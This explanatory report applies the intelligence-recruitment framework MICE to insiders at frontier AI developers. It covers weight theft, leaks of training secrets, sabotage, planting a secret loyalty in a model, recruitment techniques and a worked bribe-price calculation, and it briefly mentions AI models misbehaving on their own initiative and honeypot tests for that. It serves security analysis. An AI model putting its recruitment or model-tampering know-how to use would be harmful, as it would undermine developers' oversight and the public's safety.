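# Money, ideology, coercion and ego as motives for insiders at frontier AI developers

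## What is the MICE framework, and what could an AI insider betray?

MICE is an acronym intelligence officers use for the reasons people betray a trust: money, ideology, coercion (or compromise) and ego. They have mostly applied it to government employees with access to state secrets. Staff at frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are now in a comparable position. They have access to trained models, research secrets and systems the public has never seen, and foreign governments and criminal groups have reasons to want all of these.

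An insider is an employee, contractor or executive with legitimate access to a developer's assets. An insider threat is the risk that such a person deliberately misuses that access. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) quotes several official American definitions that also cover employees who do harm "unwittingly", through carelessness or mistake. Carelessness has no motive, so it falls outside the MICE framework.

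### The trusted-insider argument

Developers use their own models before releasing them, and sometimes never release them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix et al., 2025) defines this internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that develops it. One argument for treating it as low-risk is that an internal model has far fewer users than a public one, which anyone with an account can use, even under a false name. The company knows who its internal users are, because it interviewed them and checked their backgrounds. It also pays them well enough that they have a good deal to lose. They have signed confidentiality agreements, and they can be prosecuted for theft or sabotage.

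The historical record also supports the argument. Taylor and Snow, writing on why people commit treason, estimate that fewer than .001 per cent of people with access to classified information, or one in 100,000, ever commit it. At that rate, a developer with 5,000 staff would have at most about a one-in-twenty chance of employing a traitor, though nobody has shown that a rate for government staff with clearances applies to a technology company.

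*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) advises developers on the internal-use risk reports that rules in California, New York and the European Union call for. It recommends that each developer build a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Thorough vetting, a low number of flagged individuals and strong deterrents all count as evidence. The paper also cautions that even world-class personnel security cannot remove the risk from insiders, and that foreign agents are especially hard to catch.

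The premise that people with privileged access are "few, known and vetted" needs checking. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), roughly 50,000 people working through Anthropic's human feedback platforms used its models between May 2025 and April 2026 without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted these people, and many of the vendors had no screening that could stop even the category of threat actor that Anthropic labels CB-1. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off logging. These facts don't show that any contractor did harm, but they do show that the group with privileged access can be far larger, and far less familiar to the developer, than the argument assumes.

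### What an insider could do

The most familiar harm is theft of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model immediately without doing any research, and the developer has no control over the copy. Delaney and colleagues note that whoever holds the copy can train away the safety measures, use the model for large-scale misuse or put it to work on further AI research.

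Passing on algorithmic secrets, the unpublished knowledge of how to train better models or run them more cheaply, does slower damage but may be harder to prevent. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the research organisation RAND, point out that a company can centralise its weights on secured servers, whereas this knowledge is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads. Some of the most valuable ideas are short enough to leak in a conversation at a party. Such knowledge is highly valuable because better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

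A stolen idea is worth little to anyone without the computers and engineers to turn it into a working model. But for a well-equipped rival, it can be worth more than any single set of weights, because it improves every model the rival trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique for training models on people's judgements of their answers. Someone who obtained it before publication would have had no model to deploy immediately, but would have had a lasting advantage over everyone who did not know the technique.

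An insider can also do harm without stealing anything. They could sabotage research, including safety research, or alter a model or the training of its successors so that it behaves in ways its developer did not intend. In the extreme case, the model has a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group. Delaney and colleagues warn that such interference could compound from one generation of models to the next and be difficult to detect. Theft leaves the developer's own model intact, but after a successful alteration the developer keeps using the damaged model and may sell it to customers.

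Finally, an insider could misuse an unreleased model. Staff may have versions more capable than anything on the market, and some work with "helpful-only" variants, which lack the usual safety filters. Delaney and colleagues name biological weapons development and large-scale cyberattacks as the catastrophic uses to worry about. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, for at least six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026. In August, Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* that the company had an internal model apparently more powerful than Mythos and did not plan to release it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) connects such systems with a concentration of power inside the companies, where insiders could misuse them without outside oversight.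 That concern extends to the executives who decide how everyone else may use a model.

### Means, motive and opportunity

Delaney and colleagues divide the risk from insiders into means, motive and opportunity. Means are the technical ability to cause a harm and keep it hidden. For an insider, that is personal skill plus whatever the internal model adds beyond what public models offer. Motive is the inclination to cause harm. Opportunity is the chance to do it undetected, given the company's access controls, permissions and monitoring. Harm requires all three, so in principle a developer could base its case for safety on the absence of any one of them. The guide recommends evidence on all three, in case one part of the argument fails.

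Delaney and colleagues expect some of the three kinds of evidence to last longer than others. Arguments that nobody has the means will probably weaken first, because models keep improving. Arguments about opportunity depend on controls that someone may find a way around, which is why the guide calls for regular adversarial testing. The researchers think motive will matter most in the long run. Their reasoning concerns AI models that might misbehave on their own initiative, but much of it also applies to people. A better model makes whoever uses it more capable, and researchers who train such models need wide access to do their jobs.

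Motive is hard to measure in people. A developer can test a model's inclinations with "honeypot" experiments, which give it an apparently unmonitored chance to act against the developer's interests. For staff, the guide lists pre-hiring background checks, records of security violations and the number of people the company has flagged. Strong deterrence counts in favour of safety, but the guide proposes no separate measure of its strength.

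Background checks are also limited by their timing. *The Psychology of Espionage* (Charney and Irvin, 2016) describes Project Slammer, a US government study that began by interviewing 30 imprisoned American spies at length. The study found that spies usually do not consider espionage until they already hold a position of trust. If AI staff are similar, a clean check at hiring is fairly weak evidence that an employee will still be trustworthy five years later.

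### From wartime recruiting to MICE

During the Second World War, the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the forerunner of the CIA, looked for agents in occupied countries and appealed to their patriotism rather than offering money. *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment* (Burkett, 2013), an article in a CIA journal, reproduces the advice that OSS trainees received. An officer should learn a person's interests, weaknesses, religion and politics before approaching them, and choose an appeal that suits them, such as religious grounds for a priest. The officer should at first let the other person make any concrete suggestions. The list ends, in capitals, with "DO NOT TRY TO BUY PEOPLE".

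That rule lost much of its force in the Cold War, when the CIA wanted to recruit communist government officials with access to state secrets. Burkett writes that the average case officer (the person who recruits and runs agents) would now explain why people spy by the four MICE motives, and would think of money first. Burkett considers the framework outdated because officers trained in it look for weaknesses to exploit and miss the rest of the person.

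Sources disagree about who coined the acronym. Charney and Irvin think it first appeared in *On the Wrong Side*, the 1988 memoir of Stanislav Levchenko, though they suspect the idea was already common. Levchenko was a KGB major who defected to the United States via Tokyo in 1979, according to *The KGB's Man in Tokyo* (1988), a Los Angeles Times review of the memoir. *All About MICE*, from ASIS International, an association of security professionals, credits the CIA with the four categories, while ChinaFile credits the FBI with the acronym. By all these accounts, MICE came from the experience of people who recruited or hunted spies, and researchers tested it only later.

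### The four motives

Money covers need as well as greed. Charney and Irvin include the person who wants to pay for a relative's medical treatment or a child's education and comes to see espionage as the best or only way to do it. Burkett's main example is Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1985 hoping to avoid bankruptcy. He asked for $50,000 and meant to sell secrets only once, but Moscow eventually paid him an estimated $2.7 million. On a salary below $70,000, he bought a house for more than $500,000 in cash and drove a $40,000 Jaguar to work, and the spending helped expose him. He was sentenced to life in prison in 1994.

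Ideology is a shared set of beliefs about how the world is or ought to be. It may be the real reason for a betrayal, or a story the spy finds comforting afterwards. Ana Montes, an analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, admitted to spying for Cuba for more than 16 years. She took no pay for spying. During those years she won awards for her analysis and rose to a senior grade, so neither her finances nor her work gave her employer much reason to suspect her. Burkett writes that counterintelligence officers see a believer as a much greater threat than someone who spies for money.

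Coercion means the person acts from fear, usually of exposure or punishment. Compromise is the leverage behind it: a secret, a debt, a relationship or an earlier misdeed. In the classic version, the honey trap, an intelligence service sends someone to seduce the target and then threatens to reveal the affair. Burkett explains that people also compromise themselves when they make a mistake and come to believe that only a foreign service can save them from the consequences. CIA training discourages coercion, which tends to produce resentful agents who do just enough to avoid punishment and who may turn on the officer running them.

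Ego is the most loosely defined of the four motives. Levchenko meant a taste for challenge and adventure, and some versions of the acronym use the E for excitement. Burkett also includes grievance, the wish to get back at an employer for a perceived wrong, as with a military officer passed over for promotion or an intelligence officer sidelined over a drinking problem. MICE has no category for the pursuit of power, so ego would be the closest fit for an executive who wanted to use a company's models for private ends.

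Real cases usually involve more than one MICE motive. ASIS International gives the example of Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who felt that the Bureau had overlooked his contributions and who accepted roughly $1.4 million in cash and diamonds from Moscow. It also applies the four motives to companies. Matthew Lange, a disgruntled former employee of the aircraft manufacturer RAPCO, offered its trade secrets to third parties without first being approached by an intelligence service. He was probably motivated by both money and ego.

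### Volunteers and recruits

Lange and Ames were volunteers, people who offer secrets unasked. Recruits are people whom someone else approaches and persuades, often over a long period. In the CIA's recruitment cycle, as Burkett describes it, an officer spots a person with useful access, assesses them and develops a relationship before making the proposal. Training and regular meetings follow, and eventually the officer hands the recruit over to another officer or ends contact. The Christian Science Monitor's *In FBI-KGB spy war, prevention is the key* (1985) describes how Soviet officers cultivated Americans. The officer, by now a friend, asks for an innocuous document as a favour and offers money for it. Later requests are less innocent. By the time the recruit understands the purpose of the friendship, they have already done something they would want to hide from their employer.

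A volunteer can quickly come under an intelligence officer's influence. At the embassy Ames met Victor Cherkashin, the KGB's head of counterintelligence there, who paid the $50,000 without a threat or an argument. By Cherkashin's later account, which Burkett quotes, he told Ames that the KGB's only concern was his safety, and that it could not protect him without knowing who might inform the CIA about him. Ames took out a notepad and wrote down virtually every CIA source in the Soviet Union. He had gone to the embassy because he needed money, but what he gave away that day had more to do with fear and Cherkashin's skilled handling of it.

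An employer may be able to detect recruitment because it takes time and involves an outsider. A colleague may notice the new friend, or the target may report the approach. A volunteer may give no sign until he offers his secrets, but he still has to find a buyer, and intelligence services are wary of strangers who offer secrets because a rival may have sent them. The four motives can also explain why an AI insider sabotages research, alters a model or misuses an unreleased one, but these acts need neither a recruiter nor a buyer, so there may be no foreign contact to detect.

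## How common is betrayal, and how well does MICE explain it?

Most of what researchers know about spies' motives comes from cases in the United States. Since 1987 the Defense Personnel Security Research Center, part of the US Defense Department, has kept a database of Americans who spied against their own country. Katherine Herbig, a contract researcher for the center, used it to study 173 people in *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008) and 209 in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017).

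### The espionage database

Courts convicted most of these people of espionage or a related crime. The database also includes people who defected, died or killed themselves before a trial, and people who received immunity or pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, if there is clear evidence that they spied or tried to. The researchers took their facts mainly from newspapers, biographies and other published accounts, and looked for missing details in government files. Over many years, several coders used a detailed codebook to record each person's motives, ranking them if there was more than one.

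Herbig calls this ranking subjective, since the coders worked from documents and did not interview anyone. They preferred evidence from the time of the crime, because spies tend to describe their motives generously once caught, but for some spies they had only later explanations. The case of Brian Regan, an Air Force intelligence analyst, shows how hard it can be to rank motives. He owed more than $50,000 on his credit cards when he prepared to sell satellite intelligence to Iraq or Libya for $13 million, and in his draft letters he complained about the small pension he would get for 20 years of service. Herbig describes the case as a desire for money mixed with disgruntlement, but a different coder could reasonably have ranked his complaint about the pension first.

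In the 2008 report, 77 of the 136 people who began spying before 1990 did so only or mainly for money, and 22 because of "divided loyalties". Among the 37 who began later, 10 spied mainly for money and 17 because of divided loyalties. Divided loyalties is close to ideology in MICE, but broader. Herbig defines it as putting a commitment to another country or cause before the United States, so it includes attachment to a foreign country as well as belief in communism.

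By the 2017 report, the number of people who began spying in 1990 or later had grown to 67, and money and divided loyalties were about level again, at 25 and 24. Some of the added cases were discovered late. The authorities had also begun to treat more kinds of offence as espionage, including leaks to the press, breaches of export controls and the theft of trade secrets for a foreign government. The leading motive since the Cold War therefore depends on a few dozen cases and on what prosecutors choose to pursue.

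The table gives the 2017 figures. The first three columns of numbers count each person once, by their only or main motive. The last column counts each person under every motive the coders found.

| Motive | Main motive, 1947–1979 (68 people) | Main motive, 1980–1989 (74 people) | Main motive, 1990–2015 (67 people) | Any motive, 1990–2015 (67 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 | 47 | 25 | 37 |
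| Divided loyalties | 15 | 13 | 24 | 30 |
| Disgruntlement | 12 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Ingratiation (wanting to please someone) | 5 | 7 | 7 | 22 |
| Coercion | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Thrills | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Recognition or ego | 0 | 1 | 1 | 18 |

Main motives alone give an incomplete picture. Of the 67 people who began spying after 1989, only one was driven mainly by a desire for recognition, but it played some part for 18. Mixed motives have become more common. About a third of the spies who began before 1980 had more than one recorded motive, compared with two thirds of those who began in 1990 or later. Fuller press coverage of recent cases may account for some of the difference.

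The percentages in both reports are easy to misread. In the 2008 report, money was the motive for 47 per cent of spies with only one motive before 1980, and for 74 per cent in the 1980s. Burkett repeats these figures as shares of all the spies active in each period, but people who spied solely for money made up only 30 and 37 per cent of all spies. The summary of the 2017 report gives money as a motive for 28 per cent of recent spies, but that figure is money's share of all the motives recorded. Money was a motive for 55 per cent of the spies.

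Spies who want money also do not always get it. Herbig found that 68 per cent of spies who began spying in 1990 or later received nothing, up from 35 per cent of those who began before 1980. Across all periods, about half of the unpaid spies were caught before they passed anything on, and another quarter acted from conviction and did not ask for payment.

Taylor and Snow (1997), in *Cold War Spies*, analysed 139 Americans charged with spying, many of whom also appear in Herbig's database. They found money to be the primary motive in 55.4 per cent of cases and ideology in 23.7 per cent, which is close to Herbig's results for the Cold War. But they classed disgruntlement as the primary motive in only 2.9 per cent, compared with 12 per cent in Herbig's 2017 figures for spies who began before 1990. The importance of money looks fairly secure, but the importance of grievance is much less so because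 it seems to depend heavily on the coder.

### Volunteers and recruits compared

The Defense Security Service, another Pentagon agency, kept a similar database of 148 cases up to 1998. Fischer's *Espionage by the Numbers* used it to compare the motives of people who volunteered with those of people who were recruited.

| Motive | Volunteers (88) | Recruited by family or friends (25) | Recruited by foreign intelligence (30) |
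|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 73% | 56% | 53% |
| Ideology | 19% | 36% | 30% |
| Disgruntlement or revenge | 36% | 4% | 17% |
| Ingratiation | 17% | 60% | 3% |
| Coercion | 0% | 4% | 20% |
| Thrills or self-importance | 13% | 0% or 4% (the entry is inconsistent) | 10% |
| Disillusionment | 11% | not given | not given |
| Recognition | 3% | not given | not given |

Each column adds up to more than 100 per cent because Fischer counted a person once for every significant motive. A volunteer who was both in debt and angry with his commander, for example, appears in two rows. The volunteers' column adds up to about 173 per cent, an average of 1.7 motives each, and the column for people recruited by foreign services adds up to about 133 per cent.

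Money is the most common motive both for volunteers and for people recruited by foreign services, but the other motives differ widely between groups. Volunteers were about twice as likely as those recruits to want revenge. Coercion was almost entirely confined to the recruits, and it played a part in only six of their cases. People drawn into spying by friends or relatives mostly wanted to please them. An employer worried about volunteers therefore has reason to watch for grievances, while blackmail matters mainly where a foreign service is already active.

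These numbers cover only spies who were discovered, and some spies are easier to discover than others. Fischer notes that almost 40 per cent of volunteers were caught in the act, compared with 7 per cent of recruits. A volunteer may unknowingly approach an undercover FBI agent. Thomas Cavanagh, an engineer at the defence company Northrop, did this when he offered radar secrets for $25,000 to a man he took for a KGB officer. By contrast, Ana Montes, who spied out of ideology, continued for 16 years. The databases therefore probably overstate the share of clumsy spies who needed money and understate the share of careful ideological ones.

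Government records also include classified espionage cases that are missing from the published study, according to a 2002 Defense Department report quoted by History News Network. Herbig cautions in the 2008 report that a chart of active spies, which peaks in 1985, may reflect prosecution policy more than espionage.

### Burkett's alternative to MICE

Burkett argues that MICE gives only "superficial explanations" for spying. Money explains why Aldrich Ames walked into the Soviet embassy, but not why he gave away much more than he had planned. Burkett also thinks the framework makes case officers worse at their jobs. An officer who believes an agent spies only for money will try to control him by withholding it. A committed agent then feels like hired help, and his information may become unreliable.

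Burkett's alternative is RASCLS, an acronym for the psychologist Robert Cialdini's six principles of influence: reciprocation, authority, scarcity, commitment and consistency, liking, and social proof. MICE describes what a person wants or fears, whereas RASCLS describes how one person gets another to agree to something.

Reciprocation is the sense of obligation that follows a favour. An officer who helps someone with a visa or a minor problem has a reason to meet again and, later, to ask for something in return. A concession can have the same effect. Cialdini tells of a Boy Scout who offered him a five-dollar circus ticket and, when he hesitated, a one-dollar chocolate bar. Cialdini bought two bars, though he doesn't like chocolate. Authority comes from the officer's apparent rank, money or connections. Scarcity makes an offer more attractive because the offer may soon disappear, so the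 officer presents recruitment as a brief chance to act on beliefs the person has already expressed.

Commitment and consistency refers to people's wish to act in line with what they have already said or done. Someone who has handed over an internal telephone directory finds it easier to hand over something more sensitive, even if nobody threatens to expose the first act. Liking grows from shared interests, flattery and time together, and the officer may come to seem like the only person who understands the agent. Social proof is the reassurance that others have done the same. An officer can mention earlier agents who took similar risks, and the officer's presence suggests that a large organisation approves.

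Burkett applies this to Pyotr Popov, a Soviet military intelligence officer who sold secrets to the CIA in the 1950s. Under MICE, his motive was simply money, because he was supporting a wife and a mistress. But his case officer also reminded him strongly of an older brother who had opposed the Soviet regime, and Burkett counts this resemblance as liking and authority.

A more recent case in Herbig's 2017 report fits the same pattern, although Herbig doesn't use Burkett's terms. Tai Shen Kuo, a Louisiana businessman working for a Chinese contact, befriended Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst who was thinking about retirement. Kuo took him to restaurants, paid for his gambling in Las Vegas and spoke of a consulting firm that would need partners. He first asked for public reports, and only later for restricted and classified ones. He let Bergersen believe the information was going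 to Taiwan. The case involved money, but also friendship, favours and a series of small steps.

RASCLS is strongest on ingratiation, the wish to please a friend, lover or relative, which MICE leaves out. This wish played a part for 22 of the 67 Americans who began spying in 1990 or later. But the evidence for RASCLS as a guide to espionage is weaker than Burkett suggests. Cialdini's experiments tested how people respond to ordinary requests, and Burkett adds individual cases but doesn't compare officers who use the principles with officers who don't. RASCLS also applies only when there is a recruiter, and about 60 per cent of those recent spies volunteered. It can help explain how Victor Cherkashin handled Ames, but not Ames's decision to volunteer.

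### What MICE does well

MICE is still a good way to sort cases. If divided loyalties count as ideology, and disgruntlement, thrills and recognition all count as ego, MICE covers the main motive of 190 of the 209 people in Herbig's 2017 report. The main motive of the other 19 was ingratiation. MICE covers so many cases partly because its categories are broad, especially ego. It still helps employers prepare for more than one kind of traitor. A company that looked only for debts and unexplained wealth would have missed Montes.

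MICE is much weaker at prediction. Most people want more money, hold strong beliefs or feel underrated at some point, but almost none of them betray their employer. Herbig treats motive as only one of five elements of espionage, alongside opportunity, the idea of doing it, a lack of internal restraint and weak external controls.

Suppose one employee in 10,000 is a traitor, and a checklist based on the four motives flags 90 per cent of traitors and 10 per cent of everyone else. In a workforce of 10,000, it would flag about 1,000 loyal people and probably the one traitor. Such a checklist may help an investigator who already has a suspect, but it cannot identify one on its own.

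### How likely is at least one betrayal?

The risk to an employer depends on how common betrayal is and how many people have access. If each person with access has a chance r of betraying the employer in a given year, and people act independently, the chance that none of 1,000 people betrays it that year is (1 − r)^1000. The chance of at least one betrayal is 1 − (1 − r)^1000.

| Yearly rate per person (r) | 1,000 people, one year | 1,000 people, five years | 50,000 people, one year |
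|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 5% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 39% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 99% | almost 100% |

The assumption of independence is not quite right, because spies sometimes recruit their friends and relatives. For a given r, this clustering lowers the chance of at least one betrayal, since the traitors are concentrated in fewer places, but when a betrayal happens, it involves more people.

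Published evidence points to the top of the table. Taylor and Snow's estimate of fewer than one in 100,000 covers a person's whole time with access. If access lasts ten years on average, the yearly rate is below one in a million. Herbig's 2017 report counts 67 people who began spying in the 26 years from 1990 to 2015, or between two and three a year. Assuming a round three million people held clearances at any one time, the yearly rate would be slightly under one in a million. This is only a rough check, because some of the 67 had no clearance.

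Both figures are minimums because they count only known spies. If nine out of ten spies never become public, the true rate is about one in 100,000, and an organisation with 1,000 such people has a 1 per cent chance of a betrayal each year. For r to reach one in 1,000, the true rate would have to be about a thousand times the known one, which neither database supports.

Even a low probability of betrayal may be unacceptable. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that a single compromised insider may be enough to cause serious harm. The number of people with access can also be much larger than 1,000. Roughly 50,000 people used Anthropic's models with the biological weapons filters off. They may not have had access to weights or research secrets, but the last column of the table applies to the risk that they would misuse the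 models.

### Why AI staff may differ

Nobody has published a comparable rate for AI staff, but there are several reasons to expect a higher one. Gekker and colleagues consider commercial background checks insufficient for this work. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated human-intelligence threats to algorithmic secrets as highly feasible at all five levels of attacker capability. Foreign governments are also interested. In *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to counter state spying, and quotes the head of the intelligence company Strider saying that spies target large technology companies "in the same way" as countries.

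Betraying a company can also be easier than betraying a country. An engineer may take secrets to a competitor or a new business without meeting an intelligence officer, and may not think of it as betrayal. Gekker and colleagues point to a former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), a US government research programme's review, prosecutors had accused him of taking the secrets to start his own AI company in China. He was a Chinese national, so Herbig's database, which includes only American citizens, would have left him out.

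There are also reasons to expect a lower rate. Taylor and Snow found that 71 per cent of the enlisted military personnel in their study spied solely for money, and linked this to the low pay of the lower ranks. Leading AI developers have few employees who are paid so little. An unhappy AI researcher can also lawfully move to a rival company that will pay well for their general skills, whereas an intelligence analyst has no lawful buyer for secret knowledge.

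Ordinary theft of know-how is probably more common at AI companies than espionage is among government staff, because it requires less planning and more people would consider it. Whether the same is true of sabotage or help for a foreign state is less clear. A yearly rate of one in 100,000 or even one in 10,000 for all these acts together would not be surprising, but that is a guess. The rate can't be calculated from the public cases, because nobody has counted all the incidents or all the people with access.

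### The public record on weight theft

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but noted other breaches at leading AI companies, including an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. As of early December 2026, there still appears to be no public confirmation that anyone has stolen a frontier developer's weights.

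The best-known allegation of 2026 is that an engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025 hid a recorder in an executive conference room, where staff found it about two days later (Department of Justice, *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI*, 2026). Prosecutors have charged him with trying to intercept conversations, but had not proved the charge at the time of the announcement. Tucker (2026), in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*, reports that OpenAI had no indication that he had inappropriately accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data. The complaint does not explain what he wanted to do with any recordings, so the case cannot yet be assigned to one of the four motives.

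Other reported incidents involve code, training or model outputs. The TrojAI report mentions former Tesla engineers accused in 2019 of taking self-driving code to a Chinese company, and an intern who allegedly sabotaged model training by altering code. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that US agencies accused six Chinese firms in September 2026 of using distillation to extract capabilities from American models. Distillation trains one model on the answers of another, and can copy some of the stronger model's abilities without its weights or an insider's help.

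The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that security assessments placed both companies below the third of RAND's five security levels. In the version of that scale for algorithmic secrets, formal insider-threat programmes begin at the third level. Delaney and colleagues note that even leading developers have acknowledged they can't yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a foreign intelligence service. Because a thief copies the weights and leaves the original in place, a developer with poor monitoring might never notice.

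## Can money tempt AI staff who are already well paid?

Money was the most common motive among the American spies Herbig studied, but many of them lived on government or military pay. A large share of the staff at frontier AI developers could retire on what they already own. The sums that tempted Cold War spies might mean little to these staff, though that depends on the employee, how much they would lose if caught and how likely they think getting caught is.

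### What staff own

The clearest figures come from Anthropic, which listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Like most young technology companies, it pays staff partly in shares or options, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. In *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*, Cameron (2026) reports that employees held about 1.8 billion options at an average purchase price of $2.91, plus other awards covering more than 1.1 billion shares. At the offer price of $83, the average option was worth about $80. In *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, Compton (2026) puts the total value of employees' equity at $232 billion for roughly 5,300 people, an average of almost $44 million each.

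Few employees are close to that average. According to IANS's *Anthropic IPO creates over 5,000 of its employees millionaires* (2026), about 5,100 hold equity worth more than $1 million, nearly 2,800 more than $10 million and around 600 more than $100 million. These are outside estimates. *Anthropic's IPO Made 5,100 Employees Paper Millionaires* (Faisal, 2026) also gives a lower count of at least 400 for the richest group. If the estimates are roughly right, the typical employee has about $10 million. Each of the seven founders has more than $20 billion.

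Much of this wealth is still in unsold shares. The shares opened at $111.50 and ended their first day at $97.17, a fall of 13 per cent. After a listing, companies usually stop insiders from selling for several months, but IANS reports that Anthropic let employees other than the founders sell a limited portion from the first day. The founders sold nearly $2 billion of stock between them, less than 2 per cent of what they own.

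### How unvested shares tie people to a company

This equity vests, or becomes the employee's to keep, in stages over several years, commonly four. Employees who resign or are dismissed lose whatever has not vested. The company can cancel unvested equity without going to court, so cancellation is one of the quickest penalties available to it.

At Anthropic this tie is probably still strong. The company had fewer than 1,000 employees at the end of 2024, so at least four fifths of its staff joined after that. If their awards vest evenly over four years, they are all still waiting for more than half of their first award. Shares also give staff some reason to protect the company, though not a very powerful one. If a theft lowered the share price by 1 per cent, an employee with $50 million in shares would lose $500,000.

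Once employees have sold their vested shares, the company would have to sue to get the money back. They may no longer need the job or a good reference. They are harder to tempt with more money, but they also have less to fear from being fired, and it isn't obvious which effect is larger.

### Who has the least to lose

A buyer needs only one insider, and would look for the cheapest person with the right access. The average wealth of the staff is therefore a poor guide to how safe the company is.

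The estimates for Anthropic imply that about 200 employees hold less than $1 million in equity. They leave out contractors, such as the many thousands who used Anthropic's models with the biological weapons filters off. These workers probably received no shares. Junior employees who joined shortly before the listing may also have gained little, because an option to buy shares at close to the market price isn't worth much unless the price rises.

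Debt can undo the protection that a high income gives. Brian Regan, the Air Force analyst, had a steady salary but also heavy credit card debt. Equity can also create debt. An employee who exercises stock options can owe a large tax bill before they can sell the shares, and someone who borrows against shares still owes the money if the price falls.

A dismissed employee loses their salary and all unvested equity on the same day. They may also have to find cash quickly to exercise their vested options before these expire. They still remember the company's algorithmic secrets after it shuts off their access to its systems.

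### The price of a bribe

A person's wealth affects how large a bribe they would need. Economists often assume that utility, the satisfaction people get from money, rises with the logarithm of their wealth. On that assumption, doubling a person's wealth adds the same utility whether they start with $1 million or $10 million.

Suppose an insider sees a 30 per cent chance of being caught. If that happens, they lose their job and savings, perhaps go to prison, and end up as badly off as someone with $100,000. Otherwise they keep their existing wealth, W, and the bribe, B. The smallest bribe they would accept is the one that makes taking it exactly as good as refusing:

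0.7 × ln(W + B) + 0.3 × ln(100,000) = ln(W)

For a person worth $2 million, ln(W) is 14.509 and 0.3 × ln(100,000) is 3.454. Subtracting the second from the first gives 11.055, and dividing by 0.7 gives 15.793, the logarithm of about $7.2 million. Since the person already has $2 million, the bribe must be about $5.2 million.

For a person worth $50 million, the same steps give (17.728 − 3.454) / 0.7 = 20.391, the logarithm of about $717 million, so the bribe must be about $670 million. This person is 25 times as rich as the other but needs a bribe almost 130 times as large, because they have much more to lose.

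The table repeats the calculation with other assumptions. In its last column, the insider expects to keep half of their wealth if caught, perhaps because they have sold their shares and doubt that a court could take everything.

| Wealth | 30% chance of being caught, left with $100,000 | 10% chance of being caught, left with $100,000 | 30% chance of being caught, left with half |
|---|---|---|---|
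| $300,000 | $180,000 | $39,000 | $104,000 |
| $2 million | $5.2 million | $790,000 | $690,000 |
| $50 million | $670 million | $50 million | $17 million |

An insider's wealth protects the company only if the insider expects to lose that wealth by taking a bribe. The person with $50 million is practically impossible to bribe in the first case but would accept $17 million in the last. These probabilities are the insider's own estimates, so an employee who thinks nobody checks the logs will be cheap to bribe even if the company checks them every day.

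### What the calculation leaves out

The formula leaves out conscience, so it gives the price of a person with no loyalty to colleagues and no objection to the harm that might follow. Most people with $300,000 would not betray their employer for $180,000. The formula also assumes that the buyer pays, although most of the recent spies in Herbig's study received nothing.

Urgent need would lower the price. A parent who must find $400,000 for a child's treatment by next month may value that sum far more than a logarithmic curve implies. The formula also fails for people whose debts exceed their assets, since a negative number has no ordinary logarithm. Counting future earnings as wealth can avoid this problem, but someone who has just lost their job may not expect to earn much.

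People also judge their pay by what their colleagues get. This kind of greed doesn't fade as a person gets richer, because there is usually somebody richer nearby. An employee with $1 million in equity is rich by most standards, but may work with someone who joined two years earlier and has $100 million. A stock market listing makes such gaps easier to see. Nobody appears to have measured how much resentment they cause at AI companies.

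Some people value money mainly for what it represents. A researcher who feels undervalued, for example, might enjoy a large payment chiefly as proof that somebody else recognises their worth. The calculation would overestimate, possibly by a lot, how much money it would take to tempt such a person.

Wealth also makes a bribe easier to hide. Lavish spending helped expose Aldrich Ames, but a new house would not stand out at a company where most of the staff are millionaires.

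### Who would pay

A rival developer could profit from stolen secrets sooner than most buyers, because it already has the computers and engineers to use them. It could also hide the payment in an ordinary job offer, as a high salary and a generous grant of shares. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Escalates OpenAI Fight With New Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2025) reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accused OpenAI of hiring at least eight xAI employees and using significant pay to entice two engineers to bring source code with them. A judge has since dismissed the suit.

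An insider can also use stolen secrets to found a company. The reward is then a stake in the business, and the investors who make it valuable may not know where its technology came from. Prosecutors said Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets, intended to do this. According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, a judge upheld that conviction but acquitted him of espionage.

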